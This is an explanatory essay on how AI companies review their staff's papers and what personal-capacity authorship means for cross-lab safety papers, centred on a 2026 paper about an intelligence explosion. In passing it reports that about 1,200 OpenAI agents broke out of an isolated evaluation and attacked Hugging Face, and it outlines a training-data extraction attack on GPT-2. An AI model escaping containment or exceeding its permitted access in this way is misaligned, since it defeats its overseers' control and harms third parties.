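# Company review and personal-capacity authorship in AI safety papers written across rival labs

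## What a cross-lab safety paper is and who stands behind it

A cross-lab safety paper is a paper on AI risk whose authors include employees of two or more competing AI developers. Academics and policy institute staff are often co-authors. Companies that build advanced AI employ many of the people who study its dangers, so the employees who write these papers are experts who are also paid by the companies whose products they discuss. A reader who sees OpenAI and Anthropic on the same title page may fairly wonder whether the two companies have agreed on something or only a few of their employees have.

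### The paper of September 2026

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which appeared on 28 September 2026, clearly raises the question of who stands behind a cross-lab safety paper. It considers what would happen if AI systems came to do most of the research and development (R&D) that produces the next AI systems. Better systems would amount to a larger and faster research workforce, which would build better systems again, and this loop might squeeze years of progress into months. The paper calls this an intelligence explosion.

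They present it as a possibility. Their argument depends mainly on r, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if r is above 1, because growth in automated labour outpaces the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. If r is below 1, progress slows. The central estimates they take from earlier work range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI research. If those values held and no other bottleneck emerged, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. However, the 90% interval extends below 1 for two of the three subfields, and they say the evidence is mixed on whether computing power would be a bottleneck. They put their names to a hedged claim about what could happen, followed by a long list of requests.

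Four of the paper's 22 authors list an AI developer as an affiliation. Jakub Pachocki is chief scientist of OpenAI, Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz is Microsoft's chief scientific officer. The economist Anton Korinek lists both the University of Virginia and Anthropic. The other authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks. The paper came out through the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy (CASP) at the University of Cambridge, not through a company, as Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close*. The first author, Alan Chan, works at GovAI, a research organisation for AI governance, and the last, Sören Mindermann, works at CASP. This order suggests, but does not prove, that people outside the companies led the writing.

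The paper recommends that policymakers find out how far companies have automated their R&D, develop ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, and prepare society for the effects. Its more specific proposals are standardised reporting to governments and auditors, independent auditors embedded in the companies, limits on how much capabilities may grow in a given period, options to pause particular workloads in data centres, and international agreements with the means to verify them. It introduces most of these with the words "should consider". GovAI's own web summary, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), uses stronger language. It lists "setting a speed limit on capabilities growth" among the things that policymakers should urgently prioritise, and names Pachocki, Horvitz and Clark among the authors. The paper does not use that phrase, so anyone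 who quotes the summary can wrongly attribute it to Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who signed the paper.

Stan adds that the authors wrote in a personal capacity. Infocom, a Greek technology outlet, reports the same, and *Na taką samodzielność AI pozwolić nie możemy. Eksperci ostrzegają*, an article from the Polish radio station RMF24, explains that they signed in their own names and not as representatives of their employers. None of these accounts quotes the authors' own wording. The paper's main text and acknowledgements contain no such statement, which would usually appear in a footnote on the title page.

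Infocom reports that OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta declined to comment on the paper and that Anthropic did not answer a request for comment. This is a single outlet's account, and Infocom does not say who made the requests. Declining means that someone at the company saw the request and made a decision, while an unanswered request may mean only that nobody got round to it. In Infocom's account, none of the four companies endorsed or disowned the paper. Saying nothing is probably easier for a company whose chief scientist has just asked governments to look inside it, because endorsing the paper would invite questions about what the company will do now, and disowning it would create a second news story.

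Meta is in that list even though the paper doesn't list it as anyone's affiliation. Dawn Song appears only under the University of California, Berkeley, but Stan, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, notes that she is also Meta's vice-president of AI research. Infocom and RMF24 also give her that post. Korinek, who is also affiliated with a university and a company, listed both. Authors can thus choose which affiliations to list, and the title page may not show everyone who pays them. The September paper lists Thore Graepel only under University College London, but in June *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) listed him under Google DeepMind too. He may have left the company over the summer, or he may only have stopped listing it, and the title page doesn't show which.

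These choices affect how many companies appear to be involved. Staff from three AI developers took part, according to the title page. IT之家's *20余名行业领袖示警“智能爆炸”，Anthropic、OpenAI高管呼吁关注AI自我改进* (2026), a Chinese report that relays Bloomberg, says executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft jointly urged policymakers to act. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, leaves out Meta, identifies the company authors by their job titles, and does not mention personal capacity.

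### Four kinds of document

Some of this confusion comes from treating all documents with a company's name on them alike. Asking who chose the words helps distinguish them.

A company commitment is an undertaking that a firm makes in its own name, such as a published safety framework or a signed accord. Researchers may draft parts of it, but management settles the final wording, normally with lawyers, and can later amend it. According to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*, an article based on the *Guardian*, Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to let independent evaluators examine their models. Chan and colleagues want something close to that, with auditors placed inside the companies, but their paper presents it as an option for policymakers to consider, not a promise that the companies have to keep.

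Papers that staff publish under a company affiliation are a laboratory's ordinary research output. *From AGI to ASI* is one such paper. All fourteen authors list Google DeepMind, and the correspondence address is at google.com. The researchers write the paper, and their employer can approve, edit, delay or refuse it through publication review. Readers can infer that the work was done at the company and that the company probably approved its release, but they can't treat the paper as a company plan. An affiliation normally records where somebody did the work. Cole Wyeth, for example, also lists the University of Waterloo, but according to a note beside the name, the work dates from Wyeth's time at Google DeepMind.

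When people write in a personal capacity, they settle the words among themselves, and the employer's name serves to identify them. The employer may still have reviewed the manuscript. Co-authors also limit one another. Two of the September paper's authors had published stronger views alone. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, an issue of his newsletter, put the chance of AI R&D with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. Pachocki, in an essay earlier in September, hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become normal industry practice until shared safety standards exist, as 杨 reports in *AI面临失控？*. The joint paper contains neither view. It gives no probability for full automation or an intelligence explosion, and its proposals for slowing things down ask governments to act. Perhaps the co-authors disagreed, an employer objected, or nobody proposed the stronger sentences. All 22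 had to accept the text, so it is a poor guide to what any one of them believes most strongly.

Someone who writes in a personal capacity may also have an official say over the subject. Paul Christiano has a vote on safety matters at OpenAI as a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board and of its Safety and Security Committee, which governs safety practices across OpenAI. In the lectures collected in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he argues that developers should probably slow down now. According to the introduction, he speaks only for himself and not for the foundation or its board.

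Unlike a paper, a signed public statement has a short, fixed text before an organiser collects names, so most signatories can accept or decline it but cannot change the wording. The *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety published in 2023, printed job titles beside the names. Mira Murati signed as chief technology officer of OpenAI and Kevin Scott as chief technology officer of Microsoft. Horvitz and Andrew Barto, another of the September authors, also signed. Signing takes a minute, while writing a paper takes weeks. A statement can also include signatories who withhold their names, as 267 of 1,134 did in the copy of the "Pacing the Frontier" list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved in July.

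One person may write several of these, and one may draw on another. Clark is also a co-author of *When AI builds itself*, the June 2026 publication from which Chan and colleagues take Anthropic's report that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code by May. Anthropic stands behind that number, but nobody has shown that it endorses the recommendations that its co-founder and 21 other people base partly on it. Chan and colleagues take the figures for Anthropic and OpenAI in their main text from published documents, and they complain that much of the data governments need exists only inside the companies. The employees among them presumably see some of that data at work, but none of it is in the paper.

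### What it would mean to bind an employer

People who ask whether a paper "binds" a company may mean any of three things, and the answer for the September paper is very different for each.

In the strictest sense, a document binds a company when a court or regulator can make the company perform or pay. That legal duty might come from a statute, a contract, or a promise by someone whom the law treats as speaking for the company. Much of the worry about disclaimers concerns such promises, but it hardly matters here because the paper contains no promise to enforce. Chan and colleagues address their recommendations to policymakers and countries, and no sentence states what OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft will do. Even if a court attributed every word of the paper to OpenAI, a claimant would have only OpenAI's opinion that governments should consider certain measures.

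A paper can also serve as evidence against a company that promised nothing. Suppose a runaway AI agent damages somebody's business, the owner sues OpenAI, and the company argues that it could not have foreseen the harm. The owner's lawyers would want to cite a paper in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, agreed that recent generations of systems have become harder to oversee. The same paper describes how roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's own agents, which were supposed to work in isolation on a cybersecurity evaluation, coordinated, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Writing in a personal capacity does not change what Pachocki knew or when. A court would have to decide whether to admit the paper and how much weight to give it.

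The added exposure still looks small here. The authors take the remark about oversight from OpenAI's own system card for GPT-6 Astra (the safety report that a developer issues with a model), and they base their account of the break-in partly on OpenAI's incident reports. A lawyer would rather quote the company than an employee writing in a personal capacity. The exposure would probably be greater if a paper revealed a risk that the employer had discussed internally but never published.

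The loosest sense is an expectation that the company would be embarrassed to disappoint. Once OpenAI's chief scientist has asked governments to consider mandatory reporting on automated R&D, journalists, legislators and very likely some of OpenAI's staff will expect OpenAI not to lobby against a bill that requires it. Nobody could sue if it did, but the company would have to explain itself, and "he was writing for himself" is a better explanation for a junior researcher's paper than for a chief scientist's. Press coverage adds to the pressure, because readers of Olson or IT之家 learn which companies the authors work for but don't see the disclaimer that they wrote in a personal capacity. The soft wording of the requests reduces the pressure, because a company can oppose almost any particular bill and still maintain that it favours policymakers *considering* the idea.

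A company's commitment is not automatically legally binding either. If Anthropic or OpenAI turned away the independent evaluators, it would break a public promise, which would embarrass it far more than ignoring a paper by some of its staff. But unless a contract or statute backs the promise, the evaluators might have no more grounds to sue than a reader of the September paper.

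## How a company reviews a manuscript before release

Authors who write in a personal capacity may still need their employer's permission to publish. They normally owe their employer confidentiality about what they learn at work, so the company has a reason to read the manuscript. Neither the researchers nor their employers appear to have disclosed whether anyone at OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft reviewed the September paper, or what any reviewers asked for.

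The most detailed evidence about publication review comes from Google, where a dispute over one paper in late 2020 led to press coverage of internal emails and rules. Google has since changed its rules, and other developers may review papers differently. The steps below follow Google's 2020 process where it is documented, and the rest are inferred from what each department is meant to protect.

### From submission to decision

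Google wanted two weeks to review a manuscript before its authors submitted it to a conference or journal. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research, stated this rule in a staff email, which Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces. He added that every paper meant for outside publication went through review. The paper in dispute raised concerns about the bias and environmental impact of large language models. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote it with four Google colleagues and some outside collaborators.

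According to Dean, the authors shared the paper a day before the deadline, and someone approved it and it was submitted to the conference. He says a team from several departments read it only afterwards and decided that it fell below Google's bar. Gebru writes in her own email, which Platformer also reproduces, that she told the public relations and policy staff about the project before she wrote anything, and in two months heard nothing from them except requests for updates. Both accounts could be true, because Dean starts from the finished manuscript and Gebru from the idea. Either way, Google could still ask for an approved paper to be withdrawn after it had been submitted to the conference.

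The author's manager probably reads the manuscript first, to judge whether the work is sound and whether the group wants its name on it, though this is an inference. The emails do establish that managers also decided at the end. Dean wrote that he and another executive had made the final decision, and Gebru says her manager's manager told her to retract. An author who disputes such a decision has to take it up with the people who run her department.

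A patent reader, if the company has one, checks whether the manuscript discloses an invention that the company has not yet filed to patent. In Europe, an inventor who publishes before filing generally loses the right to a patent, while US law allows a year after publication to file. No public account of Google's review mentions a patent reader, but a company with a large patent portfolio has good reason to have one. A paper that recommends policies to governments contains little to patent, so this check should raise few problems.

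Disclosing a trade secret is more serious, since a secret loses its legal protection once it is public. Eight current and former Google employees told Reuters that the company's standard review looked for pitfalls such as disclosing trade secrets (Paresh Dave and Jeffrey Dastin, *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’*, 2020).

Security staff would look for details that help an attacker, such as a working method for bypassing a model's safeguards or an unfixed flaw in a product in use. This step is also inferred, because no public document describes security staff reviewing manuscripts at any of these companies. Security researchers have an established custom called responsible disclosure, in which they report a flaw privately to the product's maker, allow time for a fix, and then publish. A reviewer who follows this custom will delay a paper but has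 no reason to block it permanently.

Lawyers worry about sentences that a claimant could quote. One Google paper from December 2020 showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. A person familiar with the matter told Dave and Dastin that a draft had explained how this might infringe copyright or break European privacy law. After the company's reviews, and more than 100 emails between researchers and reviewers, the researchers removed the discussion of legal risks and Google published the rest. The cut was sensible from a lawyer's point of view, but policymakers may have found the missing part more useful than what was published.

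Communications staff check whether a manuscript could embarrass the company, and policy staff check whether it conflicts with what the company is telling governments. Gebru's email and the 2020 rules confirm that Google involved both. Policy staff most likely compare manuscripts with the company's lobbying positions, but this is an inference. They have the most to say about a paper like the one by Chan and colleagues, who reveal no secrets but ask governments for a great deal.

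The reviewers can then approve the manuscript, ask for edits, delay it or refuse it. Dean wrote that Google had approved dozens of earlier papers by Gebru or her co-authors, that reviewers often required changes, and that they judged some papers unsuitable. When Google refused her paper, Gebru says, the criticisms were in a "privileged and confidential" document that her manager could read to her, and she was not supposed to know who had written it. (Lawyers use the word "privileged" for material they hope to keep out of court.) Dean maintains that the authors did get feedback on why the paper fell short. But he also says that one of Gebru's conditions for staying at Google was that he name everybody he had consulted, which suggests that she never learned who her reviewers were.

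### Google's "sensitive topics" review, 2020–21

In addition to its standard review, Google introduced another for sensitive subjects. On internal web pages, it asked researchers to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on topics such as face analysis, sentiment analysis, or sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. The list covered dozens of topics, including China, Iran, Israel, the oil industry, religion, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services. Three employees said the policy began in June 2020. Google's stated reason, on one of the pages, was that projects which seemed harmless were increasingly raising "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues".

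A rule that applies before research begins leaves very little evidence of its effect. If a company cuts material from a manuscript, the earlier draft still exists for comparison, but there is no draft of a study that a researcher dropped after an unpromising conversation with the policy team.

The famous case concerned a paper on recommendation systems, the software that picks the next video on YouTube. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", adding that they need not "hide from the real challenges". An author later told the reviewers that the text no longer mentioned any Google product. Dave and Dastin saw a draft, which mentioned YouTube and listed concerns that the technology can promote disinformation, discriminatory results and "insufficient diversity of content". The published version says instead that such systems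 can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". The revision changed more than the tone, since it replaced a list of possible harms with a list of possible benefits. The published paper also gave no credit to Google's researchers, and the reporters could not find out why.

In another case, the reviewers wanted softer wording about Google Translate's mistakes. The published paper says in one sentence that the authors used Google Translate and in another that they had to "review and fix inaccurate translations", so an attentive reader can still infer that the mistakes were Google Translate's.

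The evidence for this is good, though it comes from one side. The reporters had the internal pages, correspondence read aloud to them, at least one draft, and interviews with researchers. Four staff researchers, including the senior scientist Margaret Mitchell, said they believed Google was starting to interfere with crucial studies of harm. Google declined to comment. Dave and Dastin count at least three cases in which Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. Dean counted more than 1,000 research projects in the previous year, with over 200 papers on responsible AI alone. Because three is only a minimum, outsiders cannot calculate how often Google made such requests. The reporters also could not establish whether Gebru's paper had gone through the sensitive-topics review.

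Within months of Gebru's departure, Google promised reforms. Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021) listed a more streamlined publication process among the changes announced in February 2021, when the company closed its inquiry into her departure. Bloomberg saw more of Dean's message, in which he conceded that the process had too many intersecting parts, particularly for "sensitive" research, and that staff could not always tell what counted as sensitive. He promised a single process from start to finish, with guidance on which steps a paper needed and who was responsible for each. This would have dealt with the confusion Gebru complained of. But Bloomberg noted that Dean did not address whether the ethics team could critically examine the technologies in Google's own products, which was what the dispute had been about.

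### How competition changed the rules at Google

Google's reviewers in 2020 had mainly worried about papers that made the company look bad, but by early 2023 Dean was worried about papers that helped competitors. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and in February 2023 Dean told his staff that Google would now share papers only after it had turned the work into products. He explained that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. Two people with knowledge of the meeting described it to the *Washington Post*, whose report is excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*.

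Later in 2023 Google merged its research group Google Brain into DeepMind, the London laboratory it had bought years before. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported on the merged laboratory's rules after speaking to seven of its current and former research scientists. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) carries an excerpt. The scientists described tougher vetting and more bureaucracy, including a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, which summarises the same report, describes embargoes of *up to* six months, so six months may be either the standard wait or the longest one. Two people added that researchers often had to persuade several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing. This requirement matters as much as the embargo, because a single doubter can delay a paper without ever formally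 refusing it.

Three former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to release papers that contained innovations competitors could exploit, or that showed Gemini, Google's main AI model, comparing badly with other models. One current researcher could not imagine DeepMind publishing the "transformer" paper today. That 2017 Google paper introduced the design behind nearly all large language models, including OpenAI's.

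DeepMind is also said to have held back work on other companies' weaknesses. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* mentions research that exposed flaws in OpenAI's models, and ITdaily reports that DeepMind did not want to appear "hostile". If that is right, it is a strange reason to withhold the work. Users of a flawed model would want to know about the flaw whoever found it, and responsible disclosure already gives the maker time to fix it. However, the claim comes from anonymous sources, and the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the embargo.

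DeepMind replied that it still shares a great deal of research with academics. According to ITdaily, the company acknowledged that its policy had changed and attributed the change to the merger. DeepMind and its critics therefore agree that review became stricter but disagree about how much research it keeps from being published.

*Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) is a named insider's account from a month before the *Financial Times* story. Nicholas Carlini, who studies how to attack machine-learning systems, had joined Google Brain in 2018. He writes that approval had since become considerably harder, and that he had got his papers out only by forcing his way through, "regardless of what the rules say". He blames the leadership and praises his immediate managers. He withholds the details of his complaints, so readers can't judge any particular decision. But his account fits those of the anonymous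 scientists and, unlike theirs, shows that a laboratory's steady stream of publications may reflect the stubbornness of some of its authors rather than an easy review process.

### What is public about Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft

None of these four companies appears to have published its procedure for approving papers by its own staff. Outsiders' knowledge of it comes from leaks, former employees, and the terms the companies offer outside evaluators.

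Meta's research group FAIR (Fundamental AI Research) had a reputation for openness. In 2025 Meta told FAIR to put its papers through an additional review before release, according to two people who spoke to The Information. Six people said that some members saw this as a new restriction on their freedom. It bothered Yann LeCun, who co-founded the group, enough that he wondered aloud to colleagues whether he should quit as its chief scientist. Meta had been pushing FAIR to contribute more to products and spend less time sharing work that could help competitors. A spokesperson replied, in a translation of heise online's *FAIR*, that "we have not prevented researchers from publishing". This is consistent with the report, since a company can add a review, and even delay papers, without preventing their publication. There is no public information on who does the additional review at Meta or what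 they look for.

The best evidence about review at OpenAI concerns economics research. Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* summarises a *Wired* report that OpenAI had become more "guarded" about research suggesting that AI could harm the economy. *Wired*'s four sources said that at least two of the economic research staff had left in frustration. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, then wrote in a memo that he did not object to work on "hard subjects", but that OpenAI was "not just a research institution, but also an actor in the world", and people expected it to take responsibility for outcomes. It should therefore build solutions as well as publish on problems. The memo sets out no review procedure, but it gives OpenAI a reason for refusal that a university would not recognise, which is that a paper describes a problem the company has no answer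 for yet.

OpenAI also polices what researchers share well before there is a manuscript. Around the start of October 2026 it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about its models' architectures. In a statement carried in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said that they broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that their safety concerns had nothing to do with the dismissals. The three dispute this in an open letter, covered in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They say that they kept to the working norms of the time and that remaining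 staff are now uncertain of their own position.

OpenAI has not said publicly what the information was, so an outsider can't tell who is right. The disagreement over whether the policy was clear is awkward for people who write cross-lab papers, because co-authors at different companies trade drafts and arguments for months before any reviewer sees a finished text. Publication review can't protect a secret that an author has already revealed in a comment on a shared document, so the confidentiality rules have to work from the first conversation. Korbak says the company told him that he had dealt with a third party through "unsanctioned channels", and an OpenAI employee who drafts a paper with someone at Anthropic would presumably want to know which channels are sanctioned.

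Anthropic's approach is known mainly from Carlini, who was about to join the company when he wrote. After more than twenty hours of conversations with its staff, he understood that Anthropic publishes safety work, which it treats as research, but not work on training better models, which it treats as product development. His account is a year and a half old, and he admits that he had received special assurances that others might not get. A more recent arrangement also suggests this distinction. Anthropic has given staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, "employee-like access" to its systems, and tells its own employees to share information with them except in certain categories. Those categories include "model architectures", The Wall Street Journal reports.

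The terms for independent evaluators who work inside OpenAI and Anthropic are the closest thing to a public record of what the two companies want to control in a text about themselves. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes negotiations over these terms. Two people familiar with the negotiations said that as late as 5 October 2026 both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what the evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before reach their own conclusions and decide what to publish. With new firms, it reserves the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI said that it does not seek approval over the full text, but redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

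The one worked example is a report by two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, on the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from the report. METR and Redwood also edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, and they say that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. If a company comments on the tone of a report by outsiders to whom the industry has promised independence, it probably sometimes comments on the tone of its own staff's papers too. This is an inference, though, and a company has more to worry about from an evaluator with access to confidential transcripts than from a policy paper.

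Microsoft's rules for approving its researchers' papers do not appear to be public, and there has been no leak comparable to those at Google or Meta. As chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz may outrank many of the people involved in any review of his own papers.

### Whether safety papers have an easier passage

A capability paper explains how to make a model better, while a safety paper explains how a model might do harm or how to prevent it. If reviewers mostly wanted to guard secrets, they would approve safety papers more easily. Carlini believes that Anthropic does approve them more easily, but on principle, because safety "shouldn't be a competitive advantage". DeepMind's embargo on "strategic" papers also sounds like a rule for capability work, and DeepMind does release broad papers about advanced AI, such as *From AGI to ASI*.

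The complaints suggest the opposite. All the Google cases of 2020 concerned papers about harms. DeepMind scientists described trouble over work that made Gemini look weak, and the friction at OpenAI was over work on damage to the economy. Reviewers who care about reputation will be harder on safety papers than on capability papers, since a paper on a better training method rarely embarrasses anyone. No company has published approval rates or waiting times for the two kinds of paper, which would be the obvious way to compare them. Safety papers probably meet fewer objections about secrecy and more about reputation, and the balance depends on the paper.

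A paper about future systems in general, with recommendations to governments, is probably the easiest kind to clear because it contains no test results for a named product. The company figures in the September paper were also already public, so a reviewer checking for trade secrets had little to cut. The authors may have chosen those figures for that reason, or they may only have wanted numbers that readers could check.

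Review is much harder when the safety finding is itself confidential. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed had been warning colleagues about new architectures that might make models more capable but harder to understand or control. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read it. A paper arguing that a new design would end this would have to describe, at least roughly, the design that the company least wants its rivals to see. A person with knowledge of past dealings between laboratories and evaluators told Reuters that the same overlap leads to arguments and redactions. A lenient policy towards safety papers does little to help, because the reviewer can classify the same paragraph as either safety or architecture.

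### The case for review and the case against

Some review is reasonable. Companies that build advanced AI know things that would help criminals, and a researcher may be too close to a result to notice how useful it would be to an attacker. These companies also hold information that belongs to others, such as customers' data, details of a supplier's unreleased hardware, or a flaw that another firm reported in confidence. An employee has no right to publish any of that, however good the cause. Authors working with competitors have another reason to want review, since a second reader may catch a disclosure that could get them fired.

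Accuracy is a weaker argument for company review than it seems, because conferences have their own expert reviewers to check for it. Dean said he objected to Gebru's paper because it ignored relevant work, including research on more efficient models and on ways to reduce bias. These are fair criticisms if true, but the usual remedy for a missing citation is to add it. According to Gebru, Google told her to retract the paper and ignored her detailed reply. If Google had only wanted a more accurate paper, it would have had good reason to answer her.

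The main objection to review came from Mitchell, who told Dave and Dastin that a company has "a serious problem of censorship" if it blocks appropriate research on grounds unrelated to "high-quality peer review". Carlini wants scientific papers without "the linguistic hedging of a legal brief". A company needs the power to remove secrets and dangerous detail, but both object to reviewers also using it to improve the company's image. Others object to the secrecy itself. The chief executive of Iris.ai, an AI start-up, argued in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) that DeepMind's rules would stifle innovation. She may be right, but start-ups benefit from Google's free research, and a company has no obligation to give its competitors better methods. The complaint is stronger for safety research, because a flaw can endanger many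 people who never chose the product.

Expecting a review also changes papers, even when reviewers request no edits. METR and Redwood didn't depend on OpenAI for their jobs, yet they acknowledged that their judgement calls in drafting and editing were influenced by the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. An employee who expects a hundred emails about a paragraph on copyright may well leave it out, and the company can then truthfully say it never asked for a change.

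Readers could at least learn what kind of review a paper went through. OpenAI already lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. An employee's paper could include a similar statement that the employer checked it for confidential and dangerous information and asked for no other changes. Allowing this statement would not hurt companies that review papers only for such information.

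## What several reviews do to one shared text

When the staff of a single company write a paper, only that company can block it. Several employers review a cross-lab paper, and any of them can block it, because an author can't sign a paper containing a sentence their employer has rejected. The authors can argue, or somebody can leave the author list, but otherwise every sentence has to satisfy the strictest reviewer.

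### A model of the strictest reviewer

A small calculation can only illustrate how quickly this adds up, because nobody outside these companies has measured how much their reviewers will accept.

Suppose a claim can have any strength from 0, which no company would mind, to 1, the strongest version the authors would want to publish. Each employer accepts the claim up to some limit. That limit is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and one employer's limit reveals nothing about another's. The joint text can then be only as strong as the lowest limit. A single employer accepts strength x with probability 1 − x, so all n of them accept it with probability (1 − x)ⁿ. Adding up that probability over every x from 0 to 1 gives the average value of the lowest limit:

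∫₀¹ (1 − x)ⁿ dx = 1/(n + 1)

If the authors can drop the strictest employer, the second-lowest limit applies instead, and its average is 2/(n + 1). Similarly, the paper must wait for the slowest review. The last column of the table assumes each review has a probability of 0.8 of finishing within a month.

| Employers | Average limit on the joint text | Average limit without the strictest employer | Probability that every review finishes within a month |
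|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | – | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

Adding a second employer lowers the limit the most, and adding a fourth lowers it by only 0.05. Removing the strictest of four employers doubles the limit from 0.2 to 0.4, while removing one at random raises it only to 0.25, so it matters a great deal whether the authors know which employer is strictest. Each of the four companies would need a probability of about 0.95 of finishing its review on time for the whole paper to have a probability of 0.8. If one company's edits send the text back to all four for a second month of review, the probability that both rounds finish on time falls to about 0.17.

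These numbers depend on assumptions that are partly wrong. Reviewers at rival companies are not independent, because their lawyers read the same court rulings and their communications staff read the same newspapers. If all four companies had the same limit, the average would be 0.5, as it is for one company. For real companies, the average is presumably between 0.2 and 0.5.

Reviews can also weaken a paper in different places. One company may dislike a sentence about its product, while another worries about copyright. The paper then loses whole passages and keeps the rest at full strength. If four companies each independently strike one of a paper's ten claims at random, between six and seven survive on average. The result may be blunt about some subjects and omit others, and readers have no way to notice the omissions.

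Sharing a paper may even make each company more lenient. Criticism of AI developers in general is less embarrassing to any one of them, and a company that refuses a sentence lets its competitors' employees see that it objected. If this moved every company's limit into the upper half of the scale, four companies would allow an average strength of 0.6, more than the 0.5 for one company in the original model. Companies with very low limits may also never let their staff join, so the employers behind a real cross-lab paper are not a random draw. Authors are not a random draw either. With 22 authors who could each refuse to sign, as in the September 2026 paper, the formula gives a limit of about 0.04, but the paper's claims are much stronger than that.

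### A paper by Google, OpenAI, Apple and university researchers

The best-documented case is the paper about the Harry Potter page, which lost its discussion of legal risks after company review. Dave and Dastin do not name it, but its findings and date match *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020). Four of its twelve authors list Google as an affiliation, two list OpenAI (one also lists Harvard), one lists Apple, and five list only universities.

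"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" showed that an outsider who could only query OpenAI's GPT-2 could recover pieces of the text it was trained on. The researchers had GPT-2 generate 600,000 passages of roughly 200 words and looked for signs of memorisation. If GPT-2 gives a passage a high probability, but a smaller model gives it a low one or a file-compression program can't shrink it much, GPT-2 has probably memorised it. The researchers picked 1,800 candidates this way and searched for them online, and OpenAI checked them against the original training data. GPT-2 had memorised 604 of them, including contact details for 16 private individuals. Larger models memorised more, and in one test the largest version of GPT-2 reproduced over 18 times as much as the smallest.

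The earliest public version is dated 14 December 2020. By Dave and Dastin's account the review was over by then, so comparing published versions can't recover the missing passage. But the paper does contain a trace of the legal debate. Carlini and colleagues quote, as the prevailing wisdom, a claim that models copy "at most, *de minimis*" amounts of any given work. The claim comes from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, which was arguing to the US patent office that training a model is fair use. Only the reference list hints at this. The paper refutes the factual claim but doesn't discuss what that means for the legal argument.

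Four of the joint paper's authors did mention it, less than a week later. *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?* (Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) reprints their post from the Berkeley AI research blog, which OpenMined's *Scrambling Memorized Info in GPT-2* dates to 20 December 2020. None of the four lists Google or Apple as an affiliation in the joint paper. They write that memorising personal data "likely does not constitute" the appropriate security that European privacy law requires, and they ask whether people could demand that a company delete their data from a model and retrain it. They also discuss defamation and trademarks. On copyright, they show GPT-3, OpenAI's successor to GPT-2, reproducing about 240 words of Harry Potter before its first mistake. They then quote OpenAI, which had also told the patent office that well-built systems generally don't regenerate substantial parts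 of their training data. They conclude that their findings "certainly seem to weaken this line of argument".

One of those four, Ariel Herbert-Voss, lists affiliations with both OpenAI and Harvard, and so signed a text that disputes OpenAI's own legal filing while affiliated with the company. Either OpenAI allowed this or nobody asked it, and either way it does not look like the strict reviewer. Google does, since the emails that Dave and Dastin describe were between Google's researchers and its reviewers. Nothing is public about any review at Apple. This case fits the model's basic idea, that one strict company can set the limit for everybody, but it fits the version with several dimensions better, because only one subject disappeared. Carlini and colleagues still call their attacks a practical threat, and they even use Google's Gmail autocomplete as an example of a model trained on private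 messages that could leak them.

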